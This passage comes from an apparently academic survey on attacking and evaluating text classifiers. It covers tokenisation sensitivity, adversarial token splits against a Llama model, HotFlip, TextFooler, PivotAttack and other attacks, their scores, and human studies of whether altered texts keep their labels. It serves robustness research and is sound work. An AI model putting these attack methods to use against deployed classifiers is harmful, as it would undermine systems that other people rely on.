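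A classifier receives almost the same sequence after such an edit, although a program that stores the position of each token would have to redo all of its work. Only the token-edit distance matters for converting one radius into another.

That distance can also grow without limit. Nidhögg gives a table with six rules:

1. a + a → aa
2. a + b → ab
3. a + ab → aab
4. b + aab → baab
5. aab + b → aabb
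6. aa + b → aab

In the string "aabb" repeated n times, rule 1 first turns every block into aa, b, b. Rules 2 to 5 do not yet apply, so rule 6 makes aab in the first block. Rule 5 now applies and has priority over rule 6, so it completes the block as aabb before the program changes the second block. The same happens in each block, leaving n copies of the token aabb.

If one b is added at the front, there is a free b just before the aab that rule 6 makes in the first block, so rule 4 applies ahead of rule 5 and produces baab. The block's last b is left over and stands just before the second block, so the same thing happens there and in every later block. The result is n copies of baab followed by a single b. This sequence shares no token with the original, so the distance is n + 1. One added character causes 4 token edits in a string of three blocks and 1,001 in a string of a thousand.

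The trouble arises because rule 6 produces aab, but rules 4 and 5, which use aab, have higher priority. Nidhögg mostly assumes that every rule that produces a token comes before every rule that uses it, which excludes this case. The four-rule table for "movie" and GPT-2's whole table meet this condition. Llama 3's published list of merges breaks it at the second merge. A list derived from the ranks of Llama 3's tokens meets it, but handles 110 of the 127,744 longer tokens differently from the real tokeniser, so results for the derived list do not necessarily apply to the real tokeniser.

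Under the ordering condition, one character edit to a text can cause at most

(m + 1)(m + 2) / 2

token edits, where m is the number of rules. Each table therefore has a finite maximum, which does not depend on the length of the text. Across tables, the maximum really does grow as m². For every m from 7 upwards, Nidhögg constructs a table in which one insertion causes at least (m² + 11m + 20)/10 token edits, rounded down. With ten rules, the worst table thus allows somewhere between 23 and 66.

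Inserting one letter into a text can change its token sequence by several edits. With the merge rules a + a → aa and aa + aa → aaaa, a run of eleven a's becomes aaaa, aaaa, aa, a. If a b is inserted after the third letter, the tokens become aa, a, b, aaaa, aaaa. Apart from the b, the tokens are the same but in a different order, and turning one sequence into the other takes at least five token edits. Five is the maximum for any ordered table of two rules on a two-letter alphabet. The exact maxima for one to five rules are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, where the value for five rules comes from a computation over all 308,816 such tables. These values fit the formula 2m + 1, where m is the number of rules, but the formula fails from six rules on.

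Rules that join a token to a copy of itself, such as a + a, cause the fast growth. If no such rule in a table ever has two adjacent copies to join, the maximum is at most 1 + 3k/2 token edits, rounded up, where k is the number of rules that ever apply. The table for "movie" has no rule of this kind, so its limit is 7. The misspelling "movixe" requires 5 token edits, so the true maximum is between 5 and 7.

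GPT-2's merge table has 244 rules that join a token to a copy of itself, and all of them can take effect. The first, which joins l to l, is the forty-second merge in the table. Once the table includes this merge, adding a character at the front of a text can shift token boundaries arbitrarily far along it, but adding text at the end can shift them only within the last 129 symbols. In two of OpenAI's later tokenisers, cl100k and o200k, the first merge joins two spaces, so boundaries can shift without limit from the first merge onwards.

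These results for GPT-2 concern boundaries. The quantities Nidhögg lists for the table do not include the largest token-edit distance that one edit can cause. The general formula limits this distance to about 1.25 billion for 50,000 rules, and a sharper version that accounts for the 244 self-joining rules limits it to about 12.3 million. Both limits are too large to be useful for a film review, since an average IMDB review has roughly 1,200 characters and cannot have more tokens than that.

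The calculation also leaves out the pre-tokeniser. GPT-2's encoder first splits the text into pieces, mostly words, numbers and punctuation, and then applies the merges inside each piece separately. A typo that swaps one letter for another can therefore change only that word's tokens. A piece of L characters has at most L tokens, so the token-edit distance is at most L. Deleting a space joins two words, which raises the limit to their combined length.

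This gives a practical bound when the perturbation set limits word length. Without such a limit, this source still gives no bound because, as Nidhögg notes, a piece can be arbitrarily long. For example, a reviewer can type "loooong" with as many o's as the form accepts.

### From tokens to characters and back

Suppose a method proves that a classifier's answer cannot change within R token edits, as some smoothing methods do. How many typos does that cover? Let C be the most token edits that one character edit can cause in any permitted text. Make r character edits one at a time, passing through the texts x₀, x₁, …, x_r. By the triangle inequality,

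d_token(x₀, x_r) ≤ d_token(x₀, x₁) + … + d_token(x_{r−1}, x_r) ≤ r × C

The proof covers every text within r character edits if r × C is at most R. The largest r that this argument supports is

r = floor(R / C)

A token radius of R = 4 guarantees robustness to one character edit if C = 4, and gives no guarantee against typos if C = 5. Even with C = 4, a radius of 4 tokens guarantees less against typos than a radius of 2 characters, despite being the larger number.

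The formula floor(R / C) can underestimate the true character radius, because a second typo in the same word often adds few token edits once the first has split the word. Under the four-rule table, "movue" is four token edits from "movie". Adding a second typo gives "mpvue", which becomes five single letters and is five token edits from "movie" rather than eight. Showing that the radius is larger than floor(R / C) takes a separate argument.

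Averages like those of Tao and colleagues cannot replace C in the formula. With R = 4, their highest average, 3.7, would give a radius of one character. But "movixe", which is one character edit from "movie", is five token edits away under the four-rule table, so it lies outside the region that the proof covers and the classifier could mislabel it. An average of 3.7 can come from many typos that take two token edits and a few that take ten. The guarantee has to hold for those few, and an attacker has good reason to look for them.

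For a single character edit, an evaluator can check the effect directly by generating every string within one edit of a review, tokenising each one, and recording the largest token-edit distance from the original. With an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, a review of 1,200 characters has about 64,000 such strings, which a computer can tokenise quickly without running the classifier. If the largest distance is at most R, the token proof covers every one-character edit to that review.

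The result does not extend to two typos, because the second typo is made in an already altered text, which may be more fragile than the original. Checking all pairs directly would require tokenising about two billion strings for each review.

A proof of robustness to character edits also loses precision when converted to token edits. One token edit can insert, delete or replace a whole token, so it can change up to L characters, where L is the length of the longest token. A proof for r character edits therefore covers only floor(r / L) token edits. It also covers only the token sequences that the tokeniser would produce, and a vocabulary allows many others.

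### Many token sequences for one string

Steger and colleagues use the word "revolution" as an example. Suppose the vocabulary contains all the single letters and the pieces re, ol, ution and revolution. BPE encodes the word as one token, which is the canonical tokenisation, but re, v, ol, ution is also a valid tokenisation, and so are the ten separate letters. This vocabulary allows nine tokenisations of the word, and the number grows exponentially with the length of the text. All nine spell the same string, so the character distance between them, like any other string distance, is zero, but each gives the model a different input.

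Language models are normally trained only on canonical tokenisations. To test how much they depend on them, Steger and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a letter-level language game with multiple-choice questions, such as which of four words ends in "o" or contains the most b's. They then kept the wording of each test question fixed and searched for a way to split it into tokens that would hurt the model's performance.

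The search, taken from Geh and colleagues, starts from the canonical tokenisation. At each step it scores all tokenisations within a small distance of the current one and moves to the one that most favours a wrong answer over the right answer. It stops when none of them favours a wrong answer more than the current tokenisation does.

| Fine-tuning | Canonical splits | Splits chosen by the attack |
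|---|---|---|
| Canonical splits only | 94% | 6.1% |
| Uniformly sampled splits | about 94% to 96% | 69.6% |

Both figures in the last column are upper bounds, and a better search than this greedy one might lower the 69.6% considerably. Random splits do much less harm than chosen ones. When Steger and colleagues drew tokenisations uniformly at random, the model with canonical fine-tuning fell from 94.0% to 64.2%.

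The uniform sampling in the second row refines an earlier method, StochasTok, which repeatedly splits a token into two smaller ones. StochasTok favours some splits over others and cannot produce some at all, such as re, vol, ution for "revolution" when neither revol nor volution is in the vocabulary. Uniform sampling chooses with equal probability among all tokenisations at a given distance from the canonical one. With light randomisation in training, it reduced the loss under random splits to 4.8 points, compared with 11.7 for StochasTok. With heavier randomisation, the loss was less than one point for both methods.

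The distance in these experiments adds 1 for each inserted token and nothing for a deleted one, unlike the Levenshtein distance, which counts both. Changing the single token "revolution" to "re", "v", "ol", "ution" therefore gives a distance of 4, while changing it back gives a distance of 1. A radius measured with this distance is not interchangeable with the R in the conversion formula.

Steger and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much a one-layer transformer's output can change, on average over inputs, when an attacker picks the worst tokenisation within distance k. The limit assumes bounded embeddings and grows with the square root of k, so it is twice as large for four token edits as for one. It also includes a product of the sizes of the model's weight matrices. They do not use the limit to certify individual answers.

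The fall to 6.1% probably overstates the danger for a sentiment classifier, because questions about the letters in a word are unusually sensitive to how the word is split. In a separate test, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions after seeing ten solved examples, with no fine-tuning. Uniformly random splits lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points on the letter game but by only 1.9 to 7.4 points on six ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks about science, common sense and everyday situations. The splits were random rather than chosen, and the experiments cover only question answering.

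The attack also requires control over the tokens themselves. If a service accepts text and runs its own tokeniser, the model receives only the canonical tokenisation of the user's text. In that setting, 6.1% is not an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack's inputs are outside the perturbation set. Someone who can submit only text can still break "movie" into small pieces, but only by changing the string, for example with the typo "movue".

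## Scores obtained by attacking the classifier

Researchers summarise the results of an attack in several scores, which can disagree about which of two classifiers is more robust.

### What the scores count

Accuracy under attack is a share of all test inputs, whereas the attack success rate is a share of those that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. If A is the accuracy on unaltered text and A′ the accuracy under attack,

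success rate = (A − A′) / A

A classifier with 90% accuracy on unaltered text and 27% under attack has lost 63 of its 90 points, so the attack's success rate is 70%. Some papers use a different denominator. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by all test inputs, which would make the success rate 63% here.

The two scores can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used *TextAttack*, a software library for running attacks, to compare two LSTMs (networks that read a text word by word). They trained one on 3,000 sentences from SST-2 and the other with adversarial examples from TextFooler, then attacked both with a method by Pruthi and colleagues that imitates typing errors.

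| Training | Unaltered text | Under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 59.0% | 23.7% |
| Against TextFooler | 61.9% | 52.6% | 15.0% |

The ordinary LSTM is more accurate both with and without the attack, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants correct labels. The attack has a lower success rate against the other classifier partly because that classifier gave fewer correct answers to begin with. In the extreme case, an attack on a program that calls every review negative has a success rate of zero. The success rate is more useful for comparing attacks on a single classifier.

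Most papers also report the share of words changed, usually averaged over the successful attacks. This average can rise when an attack improves. Suppose an attack succeeds on eight of ten texts, changing one word in four of them and three words in the other four, for an average of two. A better attack also succeeds on the remaining two, changing seven words in each, which raises the average to three.

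The number of queries is how many times the attack runs the classifier on a text. It is a rough measure of how much work the attack takes. A service that limits or charges for requests may limit how many queries an attacker can make.

Finally, one can record the size of the smallest successful edit the attack found for each text. This is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error, since an attack that flips a label by changing three words may have missed a single-word change that would also have worked. Texts the attack fails on have no such value, so an average over the rest leaves out the texts that were hardest to break.

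### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts:

- The goal defines success, such as any wrong label or one particular wrong label.
- The transformation generates altered texts, for example by swapping words or letters.
- The constraints reject altered texts that fail some condition, such as a minimum similarity to the original.
- The search method decides which of the remaining texts to try, and in what order.

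Their library includes 16 published attacks, four of which show how much the parts vary.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Character edits | Levenshtein distance | Greedy, important words first |
| HotFlip, word version | Word swaps chosen by gradient | Embedding similarity, part of speech, number of words changed | Beam search |
| TextFooler | Swaps with neighbours in an embedding space | Embedding distance, part of speech, USE similarity | Greedy, important words first |
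| PSO | Swaps from HowNet, a database of word meanings | None, except that common function words stay | Particle swarm |

The transformation and constraints together define the perturbation set B(x), and the search determines how well the attack explores it. Two attacks with different constraints therefore estimate different quantities, even if both replace words with synonyms. The ordinary LSTM in the previous table had an accuracy of 2.2% under TextFooler and 64.6% under HotFlip's word swaps. Its accuracy also differed between two attacks that make spelling errors, at 23.5% under DeepWordBug and 59.0% under Pruthi's method.

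### HotFlip: estimating a flip from the gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, assume that the attacker has full access to the classifier. Their method represents each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for that character and 0 everywhere else. It also uses the loss J, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. Replacing character a with character b moves slot a from 1 to 0 and slot b from 0 to 1. The estimated change in the loss is

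ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

where the derivatives show how sensitive the loss is to each slot at that position.

An attack might change the third letter of "seen" in the film review "you've seen them a million times". If the derivatives of the loss are −0.2 for "e", 0.7 for "r" and 0.1 for "w", changing "e" to "r" should raise the loss by 0.9 and changing it to "w" by 0.3, so the attack ranks "sern" above "sewn". The review has 26 letters, each with 25 alternatives, which makes 650 possible flips. One run of the classifier and one gradient computation give all 650 estimates, whereas measuring each change directly would take 650 runs.

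The estimate is fast to compute but inexact, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change and a flip changes a value from 0 to 1. The flip with the highest estimate may not be the one that raises the loss most.

Insertions and deletions shift the later characters of the word, so HotFlip treats each as a series of flips and scales the total to account for their number. To make several edits, it uses beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best altered texts (ten in the main experiment), recomputes the gradient for each, extends them by one edit, and again keeps the best.

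On AG News, HotFlip's character flips succeeded against an ordinary character-level classifier 98% of the time. Training the classifier on such flips reduced this to 69%. The training used a faster, weaker version of the attack that applied all its flips after a single gradient computation, while the test used the full beam search.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried swapping words on SST, with much stricter constraints. Each replacement had to be close to the original word in the embedding space and have the same part of speech, and function words could not be replaced. With one or two swaps, the attack made the classifier mislabel only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. The classifiers and datasets also differ, so the gap between 98% for letter changes and 2% for word swaps does not show how much more vulnerable classifiers are to letter changes.

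### TextFooler: ranking words, then replacing them

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced, needs no gradients, but it does need the classifier's probabilities. It attacks a text in four steps:

1. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the label, it adds the rise in the new label's probability. It then ranks the words by this importance score and drops function words such as "the".
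2. For the most important word, it collects up to 50 neighbours in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
3. It discards neighbours with a different part of speech, and those that make the sentence's USE similarity too low.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most reduces the probability of the correct label, and moves on to the next word.

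In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT sentiment classifier labeled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the classifier labeled the text negative with 100% confidence.

Step 3 is ambiguous. Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check as a comparison with the original text, but their pseudocode compares each new version with the one before the latest replacement, so small losses of meaning can accumulate.

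The original scores are now mainly of historical interest. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% on MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, with an average of 166 queries. On IMDB it reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, with 1,134 queries and about 13 changed words per review. The constraints that produced these low accuracies also allow texts like the "Mitt" version of the Apple news story, which few readers would accept as a paraphrase.

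### When greedy search is good enough

The number of variants grows exponentially with sentence length. A 20-word sentence with 15 permitted replacements per word has about 10^24 variants. Greedy search avoids testing most of them by making the best single replacement, then repeating the process on the changed sentence. The first step needs only 300 runs of the classifier, one for each possible replacement.

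This can fail when words interact. For example, a classifier might label a review positive if it contains "good" or "great", with a probability that changes only when the label does. For the review "a good film with a great cast", replacing either word alone changes nothing, but replacing both flips the label. TextFooler would give both words an importance of zero. It would also never keep a replacement for either, because it accepts one only if the probability falls, so the attack would fail.

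Lei and colleagues, who proved that the general search is NP-hard, also looked for classifiers on which greedy search comes with a guarantee. Let S be a set of word positions, and let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong label that any replacements at those positions can produce. The function f is submodular if, whenever A is a subset of B and i is a position outside B,

f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

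In other words, changing one more word helps less when the attacker has already changed others. The "good" and "great" example breaks this condition, because changing the second word helps more than changing the first.

If f is submodular, greedy search with m changes achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in the wrong label's score. At any step, adding all m positions of the best solution would close the remaining gap to that maximum. Their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so the best single position closes at least 1/m of it. After m steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original, which is less than 1/e.

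Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of classifier, under narrow conditions:

- One is a convolutional network without dropout or a softmax layer. Its windows of words must not overlap, its output weights must not be negative, and no permitted replacement may lower the response of any filter.
- The other is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number, with positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and is concave.

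Neither result covers transformers such as BERT. The guarantee also assumes that the search can compute f(S) exactly, which requires reconsidering the replacements at every chosen position, but TextFooler never changes a replacement after making it.

Even where the guarantee applies, greedy search can miss an error that exists, so a failed greedy attack does not certify the text. Suppose the wrong label has a score of 0.1 and needs 0.5 to win. If the best set of changes raises the score by 0.6, to 0.7, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only 0.38, to 0.48, and the label may stay the same.

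### Changing only the search

New attacks often use new constraints, which makes it hard to tell whether a higher success rate comes from a better search or a larger perturbation set. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that TextFooler's original comparison with an earlier genetic attack had this problem, because the two attacks filtered their texts differently.

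They therefore tested several search methods on the same perturbation sets, with no limit on queries. The results below are for BERT on Yelp, a set of customer reviews. Replacement words came from neighbouring word vectors, WordNet (a lexical database) or HowNet, and each source had its own similarity checks.

| Search | Word vectors | WordNet | HowNet | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
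| Words in random order | 29.9% | 53.9% | 72.3% | 61 to 279 |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 33.7% | 54.3% | 91.9% | 189 to 364 |
| Greedy over all words | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% | 810 to 3,668 |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 67.3% | 95.6% | 5,546 to 19,810 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 62.1% | 89.3% | 5,098 to 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 20,279 to 62,346 |

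The genetic algorithm and particle swarm keep a population of 60 altered texts and combine the more successful ones. Particle swarm did best here, but across all the experiments except one outlier, it needed on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for a success rate only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm beat beam search in one of 15 settings.

On these reviews, the source of replacements affected the success rate more than the search method did. With ranking by deletion, the rate ranged from 34% to 92% depending on the source, while changing the search method with the source held fixed moved it by 17 to 24 points. The search method had a larger effect with HowNet replacements on MR, where the rate ranged from 49% for random order to 82% for particle swarm, although Yoo and colleagues call the effect of the search modest.

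The best search method also depends on the query budget. The number of queries grows in proportion to the text's length for ranking methods, and with its square for greedy and beam search. On Yelp and MR, ranking methods did better at small budgets, and greedy and beam search did better at larger ones. At the smallest budgets, replacing words in random order beat ranking them by deletion, which uses one query per word before it replaces anything.

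Yoo and colleagues conjecture that the search problem may be approximately submodular for transformers, which would help explain why simple greedy methods come fairly close to more computationally intensive ones.

The search method also made a substantial difference in Lei and colleagues' experiments. Their method uses gradients to select five words at a time and tries combinations of replacements. On a convolutional classifier for Yelp reviews, with up to 20% of words changed, it succeeded 56% of the time. Greedy search with the same replacements succeeded 45% of the time, and a method that relied on gradients alone succeeded 9% of the time. They attribute part of their method's advantage to dropout, which adds random noise to the classifier's scores and can hide the effect of a single replacement.

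### Attacks from 2026

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who sees only the predicted label and may query the classifier up to 100 times per text. This attacker cannot measure how much deleting a word lowers the correct label's probability, so PivotAttack looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that keeps the label from changing. It holds a candidate group fixed, alters the other words at random, and estimates the probability that the label stays the same.

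The search begins with single words and adds one at a time until the estimated probability reaches 85%. A bandit algorithm, which samples the candidates that are hardest to tell apart more often, uses up to 80 of the 100 queries. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the search selected "great", then added "character". The attack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours in an embedding space.

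The table gives PivotAttack's success rates on four sets of reviews, with accuracy on unaltered text in brackets. Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (one billion) are language models. "Prompted" means they received instructions but no training on the task.

| Classifier | Yelp | MR | Amazon | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 9.7% (96.5%) | 47.5% (85.0%) | 15.5% (94.2%) | 30.6% (98.6%) |
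| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% (98.3%) | 32.1% (97.0%) | 6.5% (97.1%) | 29.6% (95.8%) |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 16.1% (89.0%) | 44.1% (79.7%) | 21.8% (88.5%) | 52.6% (85.3%) |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% (81.7%) | 62.2% (71.5%) | 34.9% (79.7%) | 54.6% (61.0%) |

Fine-tuning made Qwen2.5 harder to attack on all four datasets. Attack success rates are lower on Yelp and Amazon, probably because their reviews are longer. An average Yelp review has 133 words, so 100 queries are too few to test every word once.

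PivotAttack does not always beat the seven other label-only attacks, so Liang and colleagues slightly overstate its results when they say it does so consistently. Against BERT on MR, it scores 47.5%, and the next best attack scores 41.3%. But HyGloadAttack does better against BERT on Amazon reviews (16.3%), and two attacks beat PivotAttack against prompted Qwen2.5 on the same reviews. Against fine-tuned Qwen2.5, PivotAttack leads by 0.2 percentage points on Yelp and Amazon.

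They define the success rate as the proportion of examples successfully misclassified, which leaves the denominator unclear. For BERT on MR, accuracy under attack is 44.6% if the rate covers only reviews that BERT initially classified correctly, and 37.5% if it covers all reviews. Oddly, DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, scores 97.6% on unaltered MR reviews while BERT scores 85.0%, so the classifiers may not have had comparable training.

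Other recent attacks reach much higher rates under different conditions. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) introduces GAversary, which reduced a convolutional classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%. An older attack, BAE, reduced it to 27.6%. GAversary also changed more words (21% against 13%) and made more queries (92 against 59), so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the quality of its search.

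### Adversarial gain

The scores so far treat every variant in B(x) alike, whether it differs from the original by one word or ten. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, proposed a ratio that takes the size of the edit into account:

gain = D_out( f(x), f(x′) ) / D_in( x, x′ )

Here D_out measures the change in the classifier's output and D_in the change in its input. The ratio needs no fixed radius, since a large change in output is acceptable if the input has also changed a lot. The Lipschitz constant is defined using a ratio of the same form, so if the distances are the same, the gain that an attack finds for one pair of texts is a lower bound on that constant.

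To judge what counts as a high gain, Henderson and colleagues computed the same ratio for random pairs of unaltered texts. On SST-2, they measured input changes by the distance between sentence embeddings and output changes by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of label probabilities. The average gain was 0.85 for the unaltered pairs and 13.75 for word-level HotFlip attacks. The confidence interval for the HotFlip average runs from −1.93 to 25.32, though a gain cannot be negative.

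Very small denominators probably cause this instability. In one example, the attack added the words "fiorentino brio" to "a benign but forgettable sci fi diversion". The output changed by 0.60 but the embedding distance, which is the denominator, was zero, so the gain was infinite. The averages were calculated with 0.0001 added to the denominator, which reduces this gain to about 6,000, but one such sentence can still dominate an average.

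Counting changed words avoids the zero, but then the gain doesn't distinguish mistakes from correct responses. If "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was bad" and the classifier correctly changes its label, the gain is 1, because one label changed for one changed word. Ordinary pairs averaged 0.018 on this measure because unrelated sentences differ in many words. A high gain shows that the classifier is sensitive to an edit, but a person still has to judge whether the edit should have changed the label.

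### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack proves only that the classifier correctly labelled the variants the attack tried. With 50 candidates per word and no cap on the number of changes, a 133-word review has about 10^227 variants, and a budget of 100 queries covers at most 100 of them. An attack can fail because it runs out of queries, commits to a bad early replacement, or follows a poor gradient estimate. Misleading confidence scores from the classifier can also steer it away from variants that would be mislabelled.

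Some apparent robustness disappears when the attack changes. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes an attack that prepares its texts on other models before trying them on the target. On IMDB, it succeeded 97.9% of the time against a BERT model protected by the SHIELD defence, a reported improvement of 60.1% over the other attacks compared. Allowing an attack more queries can also raise its success rate. In one setting in *LBA* (2026), TextFooler's success rate rose from 26% with a tiny query budget to 75% with a tight one and 96% with a moderate one.

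BERT's results on Yelp show why a score means little without these details. TextFooler had a 93% success rate against BERT in 2019, and PivotAttack had a 9.7% success rate in 2026. Both BERT classifiers were about 97% accurate on unaltered reviews, and the lower success rate isn't evidence that BERT became more robust. TextFooler used the classifier's probabilities, made 827 queries on average and changed 14% of the words, while PivotAttack used only the labels, was limited to 100 queries and changed 1% of the words.

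A fair comparison of two classifiers therefore needs the same test texts, transformation, constraints, query budget and access to the model. An evaluator can tighten the upper bound by running several attacks on the same perturbation set and counting a text as broken if any of them succeeds. If one attack breaks 40 of 100 correctly labelled reviews and another breaks 35, with 20 in common, together they break 55, so at most 45 of the reviews are robust.

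## Whether adversarial texts keep their label

An attack program records a success whenever the classifier changes its answer. Getting from there to the conclusion that the classifier is not robust takes several steps:

1. The classifier gave the original text its correct label.
2. It gave the altered text a different label.
3. The altered text still deserves the original label.
4. Therefore the classifier is wrong about the altered text.
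5. The alteration is one that the classifier ought to withstand.
6. Therefore the classifier is not robust on this text.

A program can check steps 1 and 2 against the dataset's labels, and the choice of perturbation set determines whether step 5 holds. Step 3 is a claim about how people would read the text, and a text is valid if that claim is true. Attack software applies filters such as similarity thresholds and treats the texts that pass as valid, without testing whether they are.

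*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that an altered text may not keep its original label. A BERT classifier correctly labelled "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable" as negative. TextFooler changed "hardly" to "just", and BERT labelled the result positive with 99.8% confidence. The new label is at least defensible, but the attack counts as a success. Other altered texts have no clear label. TextFooler turned one reviewer's praise for the "beautifully articulated portrayals" of a large cast into "terribly jointed portrayals" by a "wholesale cast".

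The papers that introduced these attacks were more optimistic. Jin and colleagues claim that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the label people would give. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that human evaluators correctly classified the texts produced by its genetic attack. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), notes that few of the attacks it reviewed were designed to keep the correct output the same.

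### How many altered texts are valid

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful texts for each combination of attack and dataset, and asked ten crowd workers to compare each text with its original, shown side by side with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set. The workers often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most popular answer.

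The wording of the question affects the result. Earlier studies often asked how similar two texts were, but people may call texts similar because most of their words match, even if the meaning has changed.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked about one word swap at a time. They ran four attacks on BERT classifiers for AG News and Yelp, and showed workers 100 swaps per attack, each in a fragment of about 11 words. Five workers rated each swap from 1 to 7. Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts were valid, counting a text only if every swap in it scored at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). If q is the share of swaps that pass and p(i) is the share of successful texts with i swaps, the estimate is

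Σ_i p(i) × q^i

If each swap independently has a q = 24% chance of being valid, a text with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. The paper concludes that 96% to 99% of the successful adversarial texts do not preserve meaning.

The formula assumes that swaps in the same text are independent, but they are not. If every text contained either only good swaps or only bad ones, and all had the same number, 24% of the texts would be valid. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the dependence but expect their estimate to be too generous, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each change alone.

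Neither study asked people for the label, the subject of step 3. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) did ask them. It used nine word-replacement attacks on sentiment classifiers for IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, with texts of at most 50 words. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered texts, shuffled with five unrelated originals, as positive or negative. Their answers matched the dataset's label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. Since readers disagreed with the dataset on about 11% of the unaltered reviews, the attacks do not explain all of the 28% of mismatches on the altered ones.

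These two later studies had four attacks in common. PWWS takes replacement words from WordNet, while BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to generate words that fit the context.

| Attack | Swaps that preserve meaning | Whole texts that preserve meaning (estimate) | Texts given the original label | Texts suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | about 4% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | just under 4% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
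| BERT-Attack | 7% | under 2% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | about 1% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| None (original text) | | | 88.8% | 21.4% |

Hauser and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues rank the four attacks in the same order, but their percentages differ greatly, mostly because preserving meaning is a much stricter standard than preserving a label. "A riveting thriller" and "a delightful comedy", for example, describe different films, but both are favourable. For TextFooler, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the original and altered texts in how often readers gave the expected label. They also found that changing more words made a text less clear but did not make readers more likely to mislabel it, so a formula that lowers validity with every swap does not suit labels.

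The higher percentages also need careful interpretation, because participants had to choose one of two labels. If readers guess whenever they cannot tell the sentiment, about half of their guesses will match the original label. If so, and if no text clearly reversed its sentiment, BAE's 55.4% would mean that only about 11% of its texts clearly kept their label.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, wanted a benchmark with reliable labels, so they set a stricter rule and kept a text only if at least four of five annotators gave it the original label. They applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding that includes SST-2. Automatic filters kept only texts that fooled all three of the models used to generate them, and removed word-level attacks that changed more than 15% of the words. People then labelled the remaining texts,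 and only around 10% met the four-of-five rule.

That figure covers harder tasks than sentiment, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Requiring texts to fool several models may also have favoured invalid ones, because good classifiers should all change their answers when the correct label changes. The texts that passed still caused many errors. The average score of ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model, fell from 93.2 on ordinary GLUE to 41.7 on the new benchmark. This is good evidence that classifiers make errors on valid adversarial texts, but it does not estimate robust accuracy, because Wang and colleagues selected texts that had already fooled similar models.

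### Why the filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the replacements against WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, so "commend" is a synonym but "urge", which fits only the sense of pushing for something, is not. PWWS doesn't distinguish between senses. Of 26,600 words it replaced in AG News items, it replaced 20.2% with synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% with synonyms in the wrong sense.

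These figures are not estimates of validity, because a program assigned the senses and may have made mistakes, and because a wrong-sense synonym can leave the label unchanged. For example, "I highly urge it" is odd English but still a favourable review.

The other sources of replacements contain even fewer synonyms. Among the 30 nearest candidates in the embedding space that TextFooler uses, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in the wrong sense. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word.

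An attack could still produce good texts from poor candidates if its filters worked well. Chiang and Lee tested three kinds:

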